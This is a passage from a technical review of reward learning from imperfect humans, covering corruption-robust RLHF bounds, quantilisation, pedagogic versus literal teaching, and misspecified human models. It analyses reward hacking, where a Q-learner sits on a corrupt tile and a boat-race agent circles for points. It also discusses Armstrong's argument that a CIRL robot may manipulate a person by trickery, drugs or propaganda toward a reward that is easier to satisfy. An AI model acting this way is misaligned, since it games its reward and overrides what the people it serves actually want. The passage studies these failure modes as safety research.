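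Everitt and colleagues then considered which ways of learning values meet the conditions. Stories can describe almost any situation and are available in many places, so a robot that learns from them could have plenty of vantage points. A robot that learns from occasional, careful human evaluations could receive them in the laboratory, which is a safe vantage point. CIRL is a borderline case because the robot sees only what the human does in the current state, which gives information about states the human could soon reach. Many states may therefore have too few vantage points for a reliable majority.

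### A misread human action

According to Everitt and colleagues, researchers had disagreed about whether CIRL robots were vulnerable to reward corruption. Some argued that a robot that uses its observations only as evidence has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that the robot still observes only a signal that depends on the reward, and that this signal can be wrong.

Everitt and colleagues constructed an example with two states. The robot can go to either state at any time, or it can wait and let the human's action influence the next state. In the first state, the human's action has no effect, so the robot can't learn from it what the human wants. When the robot waits in the second state, it always records the human as trying to stay there, but half the time they move to the first state anyway.

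Two hypotheses explain this record:

- The human prefers the second state and tries to stay, but succeeds only half the time. The robot's sensors are working.
- The human prefers the first state and tries to get there, but succeeds only half the time. The robot's sensors misread the human's action in the second state.

Both hypotheses predict the same recorded actions and the same movements, so the robot can't tell them apart by waiting longer. A robot that considers sensor faults unlikely will accept the first hypothesis and stay in the second state forever. If the second hypothesis is true, the robot's regret is as high as possible.

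The example fails the conditions for decoupled feedback because the only state that gives any information about the human's preference is the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues note that misleading a CIRL robot took a much more elaborate construction than misleading an ordinary reinforcement learner, so CIRL robots may be less vulnerable in practice.

### Where human bias fits

Everitt and colleagues list irrational humans among the sources of reward corruption in CIRL, because people may systematically take worse actions in some situations. They don't claim that cross-checking solves this problem. The assumption that at most q vantage points are corrupt suits sensory errors, since a broken sensor affects what the robot observes in one place, whatever the observation is about. They expect other assumptions to suit irrational humans better. However, they say the source of the corruption doesn't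 matter in the standard model, where each state has one observed reward. Methods designed for that model should therefore also apply to human bias.

Many human biases depend on what a person is judging, regardless of where the robot is. Someone who underestimates how long writing takes will probably do so at home, in the office and in the laboratory. If a robot with q set at 2 observes this person's plans from five places, it gets the same error five times and treats the agreement as proof.

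Temptation is a more favourable case because it depends on how close the doughnut is. An order placed a week ahead might be a safe place to observe what the person wants. But the robot can't learn from the data that the earlier order is the one to trust. A designer has to supply that judgement, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### Quantilisation

If cross-checking is impossible, the robot can limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilisation, an idea from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In their version, the robot first visits every state. It then chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, goes there and stays.

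The guarantee comes from comparing the number of good states with the number of corrupt ones. Let |S| be the total number of states, all of them risky. Because high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states have a true reward of δ or more. In the worst case, the q corrupt states are all worthless but appear to be above the threshold. The probability of picking one of them is then at most q/((1 − δ)|S|), and any other state above the threshold is worth at least δ. The average true reward per step is therefore at least

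δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|))

A high threshold admits only very good states, but it also leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the best compromise, δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). At this threshold, the reward is at least (1 − √(q/|S|))². No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

The limit on regret is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same assumptions, the robots in the earlier theorem could have a regret close to 1.

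The result requires an easy environment, meaning that the number of states is finite, the robot can visit them all and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common. The corruption must also stay the same over time, and the designer needs to know roughly how many states are corrupt to set the threshold.

Suppose a menu has 100 dishes whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a human's weaknesses distort the evidence about four of them, quantilisation limits regret to 0.36. If the human has a weakness for sweet things and 40 dishes are sweet, the limit rises to 0.86, which is little protection. Quantilisation therefore suits narrow weaknesses better than broad ones, because a single bias can corrupt a whole category.

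Other ways of adding randomness don't give the same protection as quantilising. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth nearly 1, and every other action leads to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. A robot that chooses at random among actions nearly always reaches the corrupt state. A quantilising robot chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the honest one.

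In most real tasks, a robot can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues defined a version that chooses among policies, weighted so that the candidates get their rewards from different states. Without the weighting, many of the candidates might be different routes to the same shower. The guarantee is usually much weaker, because a robot that spends most of its time travelling collects little reward from any one state. This version also has to estimate the value of every possible fixed policy, which is impractical.

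They expect quantilisation to work well in the boat race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so a slightly lower threshold would admit many ways to win.

They tested the simple version against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward, on a small grid. Goal tiles were worth 0.9, empty tiles were worth 0.1, and one corrupt tile appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs. The last column is calculated from the definition, under which the robot chooses with equal probability among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile at all three thresholds.

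| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Expected from the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilisation earned far more on average, though individual runs varied widely because a robot that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. The results with two or four goals are close to what the definition predicts, but two of the three results with one goal are far below the prediction, so the program may not have chosen evenly between the two tiles. The grid doesn't test the regret bound, because high rewards are rare on it.

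### Preference learning with a share of corrupt answers

A separate line of work applies the same idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system infers a reward from their choices. This work assumes that most comparisons follow the Boltzmann model and that a limited share could be wrong in any way.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a fixed set of N comparisons. An attacker who has seen the data may change up to a share ε of them, altering either the answers or the records of what people compared. Mandal and colleagues intend the same assumption to cover noisy human judgement. They estimate the reward by trimming, which means maximising

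Σ log P(answer | θ), summing over the best (1 − ε)N comparisons

over both θ and the choice of which comparisons to keep. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps the comparisons that the current θ explains best, then refits θ to those, and stops when the fit barely improves. When the data leave several rewards plausible, a further step chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

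Trimming works on a mild weakness. The human who takes the doughnut at 40 lunches in 100, instead of the expected 27, produces about 13 corrupt lunches. If the robot discards the 13 that fit worst, all of them doughnuts, it is left with 27 doughnuts and 60 salads. It then infers that the salad is better by 0.8, closer to the true figure of 1 than the 0.4 it infers without trimming. If the record had been clean, with 27 doughnuts, the same trimming would have left 14, and the robot would have overestimated the difference as 1.65.

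For the tempted eater who takes 70 doughnuts, trimming makes things worse. The corrupt share is now 43%, and the 30 salads fit worst. A robot that discards the 43 worst-fitting lunches will throw out every salad, which removes all the evidence of what the human really values.

Mandal and colleagues' guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible outcomes. If no comparison contains much information about some feature, a few corrupt answers can determine the weight the robot infers for it. When the comparisons vary in every direction, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 1%, these three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by constants that can be large.

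Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improved the ε^(1/4) to a square root for the easier case in which only the answers can be corrupt. Their estimate of the reward, from n comparisons with d features and a corrupt share α, has an error of order

√α/γ + (1/γ) × √(d/n)

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but the first doesn't depend on n. The factor 1/γ is 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B limits the size of the reward weights, so it is about 5 when B is 1 and about 150 when B is 5. Zhou and colleagues found that Mandal and colleagues' bound lacked this factor because of an error in the proof. The July 2026 version of that paper has a bound with an exponential factor.

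The factor reflects how little corruption it takes to hide a strong preference. If one option is better by 5, people choose the worse one 0.7% of the time. Flipping another 1% of the answers to the worse option lowers the inferred difference to about 4.1. If the true difference is 1, the same change lowers it only to 0.95.

Better algorithms can reduce the remaining error but can't remove it. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) shows this with a milder version of the mirror-image argument. The reward is usually 0 in two possible worlds, but occasionally it is a large positive number in the first and the same number with a minus sign in the second. Corruption can add fake negative rewards in the first world and fake positive ones in the second until the two records look identical. If 10% of rewards are corrupt and the scale of the rewards is 1, the true averages are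 +0.09 and −0.09, and the learner can't tell which is right. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) describes the same limit for a standard statistical model of corrupt data, in which no estimator converges on the truth if a fixed share of the data is corrupt.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended these guarantees to several agents with separate preferences. The loss is again almost proportional to the share of corrupted data when the data cover everything. It grows with the square root of that share when the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single agent.

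### Errors that last

Other guarantees cover a robot that keeps learning as it acts, and they limit the total corruption over time. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, apply this directly to human irrationality. They assume that people's judgements improve with practice, so that the error at round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. The total error over T rounds is then of order T^ρ. They proved that no learner can guarantee a regret below the order of

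max(√T, T^ρ)

and gave an algorithm that comes close to this limit. Over 10,000 rounds, T^ρ is 100 if ρ is 0.5 and 1,000 if it is 0.75. If ρ is 1, the human's errors need never fade, and T^ρ equals the number of rounds.

Cheng and colleagues had expected fading human error to be easier to handle than a deliberate attack, but their limit has the same form as earlier limits for attacks. They take this only as a hint that fading error may be no easier, because the earlier results concern different kinds of choice.

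Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow errors that are systematic and persistent, and let the robot consult M sources at once. For each source, they add up how far its probability of preferring an option departs from that of an ideal judge, and assume that the total over K episodes is at most ω. Their algorithm has a regret of order

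√(K/M) + ω

and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. With 10,000 episodes and ω = 50, consulting 100 sources instead of one reduces the first term from 100 to 10, but the second stays at 50. Ignoring the imperfection and pooling all the answers can be much worse, with a regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 in this case.

The tempted eater departs from the model's prediction by 0.43 at every lunch, so ω is 0.43K over K lunches. The guarantee therefore allows a constant loss per lunch, however many lunches there are. Asking more people with the same weakness doesn't help.

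*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) is closer to CIRL, because the learner watches a person's actions instead of asking for comparisons. Corruption is the number of rounds in which the person's action was not optimal, and the learner doesn't have to know this number in advance. The tempted eater's choices would count as corrupted at seven lunches in ten.

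Corrupted answers can add more regret when the learner is risk-averse. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that judges a policy by its average result over the worst share α of outcomes, when an attacker may flip up to C answers. The part of its regret bound due to flipped answers is proportional to C/α, while the ordinary statistical part is proportional to √(1/α). If the learner considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, each flipped answer therefore adds 20 times as much to the bound as it would if the learner considered the average over all outcomes, while the statistical part is only about 4.5 times as large.

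Answers from people who are consistently wrong can still be informative. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a level of trust for each person along with the reward, and reverses the answers of anyone whose trust is negative. But reversing both the reward and everyone's trust would fit the answers equally well, so the method finds the right reward only if most people are reliable.

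*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies cases where most of the feedback is wrong in certain contexts. No way of combining the feedback can then recover the truth, so the learner needs outside audits, which are also sufficient. An audit serves the same purpose as a safe vantage point. For a weakness that most people have when hungry, the audit might consist of asking them when they are not hungry, but someone has to tell the robot to trust those answers.

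## Letting the interaction correct for human error

The approaches described so far mostly learn from a record of what the human did, as if the human had acted alone. In CIRL, the human knows that the robot is learning and wants it to succeed. The human can teach by choosing actions that make their goal obvious, and the robot can try something, watch the reaction and change course. On this view, the interaction itself corrects for human error. How well this works depends on whether people do teach and whether the robot can tell teaching from ordinary behaviour.

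*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) defines a literal human as one who simply pursues the task and a pedagogic human as one who chooses actions that inform the robot. A literal robot interprets actions as those of a literal human, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching.

### When a worse action is a better signal

In the kitchen example, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. With two rounds, the two players can prepare four units in all. The robot begins with meat, which both dishes need. A human who wants soup should prepare tomatoes. According to the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, a human who wants a sandwich should do nothing.

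Someone cooking alone would gain nothing by waiting. Bread would be a useful start on the sandwich, but soup needs bread too, so the robot could be left unsure which meal the person wants. After the person waits, there is still time to add the two more units the sandwich needs but not the three more that soup needs, so the robot can infer that the person wants the sandwich.

A literal robot would have to explain the wait as a mistake. But a departure from the best solo behaviour isn't always a bias, so a robot can't find human errors just by comparing people with an optimal solo planner. It also has to consider what the human expected it to do next.

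In Malik and colleagues' games with three ingredients, human-robot pairs that played optimally always prepared the right dish. When the human cooked as if alone and the robot interpreted them literally, the pair failed up to half the time.

### Planning around an imperfect human

Computing such solutions used to be very slow because the original method searched over every rule that assigns a human action to each possible theta. With four recipes and four actions (three ingredients or waiting), there are 4^4 = 256 such rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's four actions.

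Malik and colleagues avoided this search by using the fact that the human knows theta. Once the robot has a plan, it can work out how a human with each theta would respond. A plan σ consists of an action a_R for now and a rule v, which gives the robot's next plan, v(a_H), after each human action a_H. Let α_σ(s) be the value of following σ from state s, where s includes theta. The value of an action to the human is then

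Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α_v(a_H)(s′), summing over next states s′

The human's action changes the robot's next plan as well as the state of the kitchen. Waiting has a high value because it leads to a plan for making a sandwich.

If the human always picks the best action, the modified Bellman update is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

Malik and colleagues proved that this update still finds an optimal solution. With two ingredients and three recipes, the update cut computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory and the new one took 0.16 seconds.

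For an imperfect human, an average replaces the maximum:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H, σ), summing over a_H

Here π_H is the human model, which maps action values to action probabilities. The robot now plans for the human's mistakes as well as their signals.

The condition is that the human's choices depend on these values. A Boltzmann-rational human meets it at any beta, and so does one who usually picks the best action but chooses at random a fixed share of the time.

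Many of the biases in earlier sections don't meet this condition, because Q_H contains the true transition probabilities, the true discount factor and the robot's actual plan. Someone who misunderstands how the world works, discounts the future too heavily or misjudges the robot chooses by different values. Q_H is also an average over outcomes, so it leaves out what a risk-averse person cares about, and it can't represent habits that depend on past actions. Temptation fits only if the designer specifies which option is tempting. A rule based on the values alone could make the tempted eater prefer the worse lunch, but it would also make a person who truly valued doughnuts prefer salad.

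A designer could sometimes compute a second set of values from the human's own beliefs or discounting, and have the simulated human choose by those. But the designer would then once again need to know the human's bias.

The game can reduce errors that become rarer as the stakes rise, as the lunch example shows. Suppose the robot will serve whatever the human eats today for the next nine days, so that choosing salad over the doughnut is worth 10 more rather than 1 more. A Boltzmann-rational human with a beta of 1 chooses the doughnut 27% of the time when one lunch is at stake, but only about once in 22,000 times when ten are.

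The tempted eater, who takes the doughnut seven times in ten, behaves as if it carried a bonus of about 1.85. If the bonus stays the same when ten lunches are at stake, they take the doughnut only about three times in 10,000. If they also discount hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, the ten lunches count as only 2.9 lunches, and they take it one time in four. If they don't realise that the robot is learning, they still take it seven times in ten. Teaching helps most when the human understands what the robot will do and cares enough about later consequences.

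### How much teaching helped in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues paired four simulated humans with four robots in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the proportion of games in which each pair made the right dish.

| Actual human | Robot expects an optimal pedagogic human | Robot expects a noisy pedagogic human | Robot expects an optimal literal human | Robot expects a noisy literal human |
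|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal pedagogic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Noisy pedagogic | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Optimal literal | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Noisy literal | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

When the robot expected teaching, a noisy pedagogic human succeeded in 96% or 97% of games and a noisy literal human in only 36% to 41%. Modelling the noisy literal human correctly raised success only to 48%, because a correct model can't recover information that the human's actions don't contain.

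Whether the human taught mattered more than whether the robot expected teaching. When paired with the noisy pedagogic human, the robot that expected an optimal literal human did as well as the robots that expected teaching.

Better communication may not explain the whole gap between the two noisy humans. Both are Boltzmann-rational, but the pedagogic human's action values include the robot's response. An action that would ruin the dish by misleading the robot looks worse to this human, who therefore chooses it less often, as in the case of the ten lunches. The noisy literal human may therefore have made more mistakes, and a wrong ingredient can spoil a dish even if the robot knows the recipe.

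These errors were random. A follow-up test added a systematic bias towards waiting, which could mislead the robot because waiting can be a signal. The human received a reward of 0.25 each time they waited, compared with 1 for the right dish. Pairs with a pedagogic human again did better. But the bias was mild, since a human would rarely give up the dish for a bonus that small.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Participants played a two-round version with two virtual robots and knew which one, the pedagogic robot, was designed to interpret their actions as teaching. Success rates were similar with two, three or four recipes, but with five the pedagogic robot did significantly better. Averaged over all the games, its advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), though ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said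 that they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without much prompting, at least in a short game after an experimenter has told them that one of the robots is a student.

### When the robot expects teaching that doesn't come

In practice, a robot may not know whether a person is teaching, so Milli and Dragan asked which wrong guess costs more. Let H_0 and R_0 be the literal human and robot, H_1 and R_1 the pedagogic ones, and U the payoff that the pair shares. Milli and Dragan proved that

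U(H_1, R_1) ≥ U(H_1, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_0) ≥ U(H_0, R_1)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human is assumed to do at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, which doesn't require optimal teaching. A pedagogic robot with a literal human can therefore at best match a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

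They illustrate the difference with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, the literal human walks on either surface equally often, while the pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the human take the pavement. The literal robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden, and the pedagogic robot becomes certain of it. The pedagogic robot is therefore treating an arbitrary choice as proof if the human is literal, whereas the literal robot is only less confident than it could be if the human is pedagogic.

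Milli and Dragan tested this on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group simply played for points. The other knew that a second person would learn from their demonstration and that this learner's score would add to their payment.

As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot inferred the reward significantly less accurately from the first group than the literal robot did from the second. The pedagogic robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal robot with the people who were trying to teach, where the theory had predicted it would do better. Real teaching evidently differed from the model, even though cognitive scientists had fitted that model to the same kind of data.

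Part of the reason is that people in the teaching group varied. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. Some other difference between the people and the model must have caused the rest of the shortfall.

A robot that assumed a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour did no better, although the mixture predicted people's actions much more accurately. Milli and Dragan then gave an example in which the better predictive model is worse at inferring rewards. There are nine observations, three from people with reward A and six from people with reward B. A third of the observations in each group show the same ambiguous behaviour. A robot that starts with even odds and uses an accurate model therefore stays at even odds after seeing this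 behaviour. A less accurate model overestimates the behaviour's frequency among people with reward B as two thirds, so the robot gives B a probability of 2/3. This is correct, because two of the three ambiguous observations come from people with reward B.

For the three ambiguous cases, the probability assigned to the true rewards is 0.125 under the accurate model and 0.148 under the inaccurate one. (The exponent printed in the paper would make the second figure lower, but the paper's data give 0.148.) The inaccurate model does better only because it compensates for a wrong prior. If the robot had known that two thirds of the observations came from people with reward B, the accurate model would have been better for inference too.

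Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones, instead of robots that assume more about their teachers.

### The case for expecting teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave the human with no way to get what they want. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to a stack of two, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human who wants A must put their block at the side, but one who wants B can do either. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of A, and a literal robot that gave A a probability of b now gives it

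2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the new belief is 0.33, so the robot still expects B and puts its block on top. If the human puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. The robot builds B either way, and making it assume a more rational human doesn't help.

A pedagogic human who wants B puts their block on top, because a literal robot can't mistake that for A. Putting the block on the side then signals A. A robot that expects this reasoning builds the right shape from any starting belief above zero, and the human loses nothing by signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games with this property, one round of such reasoning produces an optimal solution.

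The same example illustrates Milli and Dragan's warning. Suppose one person in five wants A. If people are literal, the literal robot satisfies the 80% who want B, but the pedagogic robot satisfies only 60%, because half of those who want B put their block at the side and get A. If people are pedagogic, the literal robot still satisfies 80% and the pedagogic robot satisfies everyone. A robot that expects teaching therefore gives more control to people who understand the convention but serves the others less well.

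Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove their result for a human at the limit of perfect rationality and exclude clearly suboptimal moves, such as placing a block far from the others. They report no tests with people. A person who habitually built upwards would signal B regardless of what they wanted, and the robot would infer that they wanted B.

### A larger game with real people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried the approach in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The human builds a house from a plan that the robot can't see, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. The reward is +1 for each correct change and -1 for each wrong one. The robot's neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the robot's actions.

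Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a human model and trained the robot to respond to it, rather than looking for an optimal pair of policies, so the choice of model was crucial. They compared eight models. Two maximised reward, one of them with noise that made it roughly Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated five people recorded over 18 building sessions, half of which included a human helper. The other three combined this imitation with a search for high-reward actions. The table shows the reward-maximising models and the versions of the others trained on all the sessions. Cross-entropy measures prediction error, so lower is better.

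| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward with noise | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and searches | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reward-maximising models predicted people badly and built much too fast. When Laidlaw and colleagues tested each robot with all eight models, the robots trained on these two did worst, and those trained on imitation plus search did best. This is evidence against relying on the Boltzmann model in a complex game, although the noisy version only approximated it.

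Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the best robot with 16 new people. Each participant built the same house alone, with this robot, with a robot trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new robot and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating robot and 4.0 for the human expert.

Participants were impressed by how the robot learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks, the person could break one or two and it would remove the others. Here the interaction corrected the robot's errors rather than the person's. The participants had a plan to follow, so they knew what they were supposed to want. The human models could reproduce the slips and slow play of the people in the recordings, but the study did not test people who consistently build something they later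 regret.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The robots above plan with a human model chosen or trained beforehand. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), both players instead learn over T rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The robot sees only the action and responds, and both then observe the reward.

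With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of policies, too many to search. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms for both players that approach 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that target grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to robot policies, the growth slows to roughly √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

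These guarantees require more of the human than any of the work above, and people are unlikely to meet the requirements unaided. The human must see their preference correctly every round, use all the past preferences to compute a joint plan, and follow their half of it. The algorithm changes this plan only rarely so that the robot can keep up.

The robot's half is more realistic, since any learner that adapts well to occasional changes will do. Such a robot could probably cope with a stable human bias as well. If serving doughnuts on request kept earning nothing, it would learn to answer the request with salad. But it can do this only because it observes the true reward, which a CIRL robot does not. If the reward came from the human's own ratings, any bias in them would again distort what the robot learns.

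### A robot that influences the behaviour it learns from

Interaction also lets the robot change the human. Stuart Armstrong raised this objection in his post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. He argues that CIRL falsely assumes that the human knows theta and that the human is either rational or noisy in a specific way.

In his example, the robot first chooses whether to manipulate the human, perhaps by trickery, drugs or propaganda. The human will pursue one reward if manipulated and another if not. The robot can predict both outcomes, but it still has to decide what this human wants.

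The robot could treat the manipulated behaviour as irrational and the other reward as the true one, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour can't establish this. A robot that could already recognise all its manipulative actions would not have this problem.

Alternatively, the robot could assume the human has a single compound reward: they want salad if left alone and doughnuts if manipulated. This requires rewards that depend on past actions, which standard CIRL doesn't allow. With that extension, the robot is technically only learning a fixed theta. In practice, the robot's first action still decides which reward the human will pursue, and the robot will tend to pick the one that is easier to satisfy.

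Whether the robot manipulates the human even depends on how the rewards are scaled. Suppose the robot expects to earn 5 by providing salad to an unmanipulated human and 9 by providing doughnuts to a manipulated one, so it manipulates the human. If the doughnut reward were halved, the robot would expect only 4.5 from manipulation and would leave the human alone. The human would behave exactly the same under either scale, so the robot cannot learn from the human's behaviour which scale is right.

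Armstrong considers adjusting the scales so that the robot has no reason to prefer either reward. To do that, the robot would have to know which rewards are compound, but one can rewrite any simple reward as a compound of others. A preference for simplicity might not help, because a person whom the robot has injected with heroin could look like a heroin maximiser, which is much simpler to describe than the actual person.

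This weakens the argument that a CIRL robot has little to gain from manipulating the human because it can't change the true reward. That argument works only if the robot distinguishes the true reward from whatever the human pursues after being manipulated. The influence can also be milder than drugs. For example, a robot can determine whether it sees a tempted person choose a doughnut by deciding whether to leave the doughnuts in sight.

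One commenter replied that standard CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation. Both players see the whole state of the world, so the human's state of mind isn't part of it. The model would need a hidden human state that the robot's actions could alter. This would let the robot predict its influence, but it wouldn't determine which state of mind should count.

Another commenter accepted the criticism but thought it minor, since an AI can't be expected to work out what people want if they are irrational or don't know it themselves. Armstrong appears to have replied that the problem is fundamental. The commenter's point is strongest for someone with no settled preference, and weaker for someone who had one before the robot interfered.

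Armstrong also suggests that the human might use their first action to tell the robot which of the two rewards to pursue. The human would have to know that manipulation was possible and be able to express a preference about it in time. The tempted eater, for example, could order salad a week ahead and ask the robot to keep the doughnuts out of sight.

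## How much reward error a wrong human model causes

Whichever approach a designer takes, the robot's human model will be at least slightly wrong. Improving the model will steadily make robots more helpful if small errors in it cause only small errors in the reward, but there is no such guarantee if a tiny error can reverse the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that reward learning does improve as human models improve. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who began their work on the question with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came to believe that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

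### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues compare the human's real policy, π*, with the policy the robot assumes, π̃, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a single state this is

KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a) × log[π*(a) / π̃(a)], summing over actions

The divergence is 0 if the two policies agree, and it grows if the human often takes actions that are unlikely under the model. It is infinite if the human takes an action that has zero probability under the model. The weighted policy divergence is the average of this divergence over the states the human visits, given the human's true reward. The worst-case policy divergence is its largest value in any state and for any reward.

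In the lunch example, the robot assumes a beta of 1, and the salad is really better by 1. The human who takes the doughnut at 40 of 100 lunches diverges from this model by 0.04. The tempted eater, who takes it at 70, diverges by 0.40.

The robot in this work makes a single estimate of the reward parameter, θ̃, the value that makes the human's actions most likely under its model of the human. The reward error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameter θ*.

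### A small bias that causes a large error

Hong and colleagues first give a pessimistic result for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the worst-case divergence from the model, however small, some human within that limit leads the robot to a large reward error. Each observed action is also this human's most likely action in its state. According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters. The proof supports only a quarter, and an error above half is not always possible. If theta lies between 0 and 1, the largest squared distance is 1, but a robot that infers 0.5 cannot have a squared error above 0.25.

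In one example, θ and the action a are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a human with a high θ prefers high actions. The robot sees one action close to 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But humans with θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one, so a θ near 0 best explains the action.

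The divergence can still be small because the interval is narrow. If the interval contains a thousandth of the human's choices, the divergence is about 0.02. But then the robot is very unlikely to see only actions from inside it. Hong and colleagues similarly consider the case improbable because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that happen to be in the data.

### When the error stays in proportion

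Their main theorem rules out such spikes by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameter. In plain words, if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against theta, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount c. It can have only one peak. As theta rises, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. Under this assumption,

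average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × weighted policy divergence

The average is over the data sets the human might produce. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

The lunch example meets the condition if theta, the amount by which the salad is better, lies between −1 and 1, and the doughnut's pull acts like a constant bonus. The limit on the squared error is then 0.57 for the milder weakness and 15.5 for the tempted eater, while the actual squared errors are 0.35 and 3.4. The tempted eater's divergence is ten times as large, and the squared error is roughly ten times as large, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two dishes. The limit of 15.5 adds no information, because the range of theta already keeps the squared error to at most 4.

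The theorem shows only that a better human model lowers an upper limit on the reward error. The error itself can still rise, although Hong and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that every improvement in the model improves the inferred reward. Suppose the human is Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 1 and the salad is better by 1. A robot that assumes a beta of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.03 and infers a difference of 2, for a squared error of 1. A robot that assumes a beta of 2 predicts the human worse, with a divergence of 0.08, but it infers a difference of 0.5, for a smaller squared error of 0.25.

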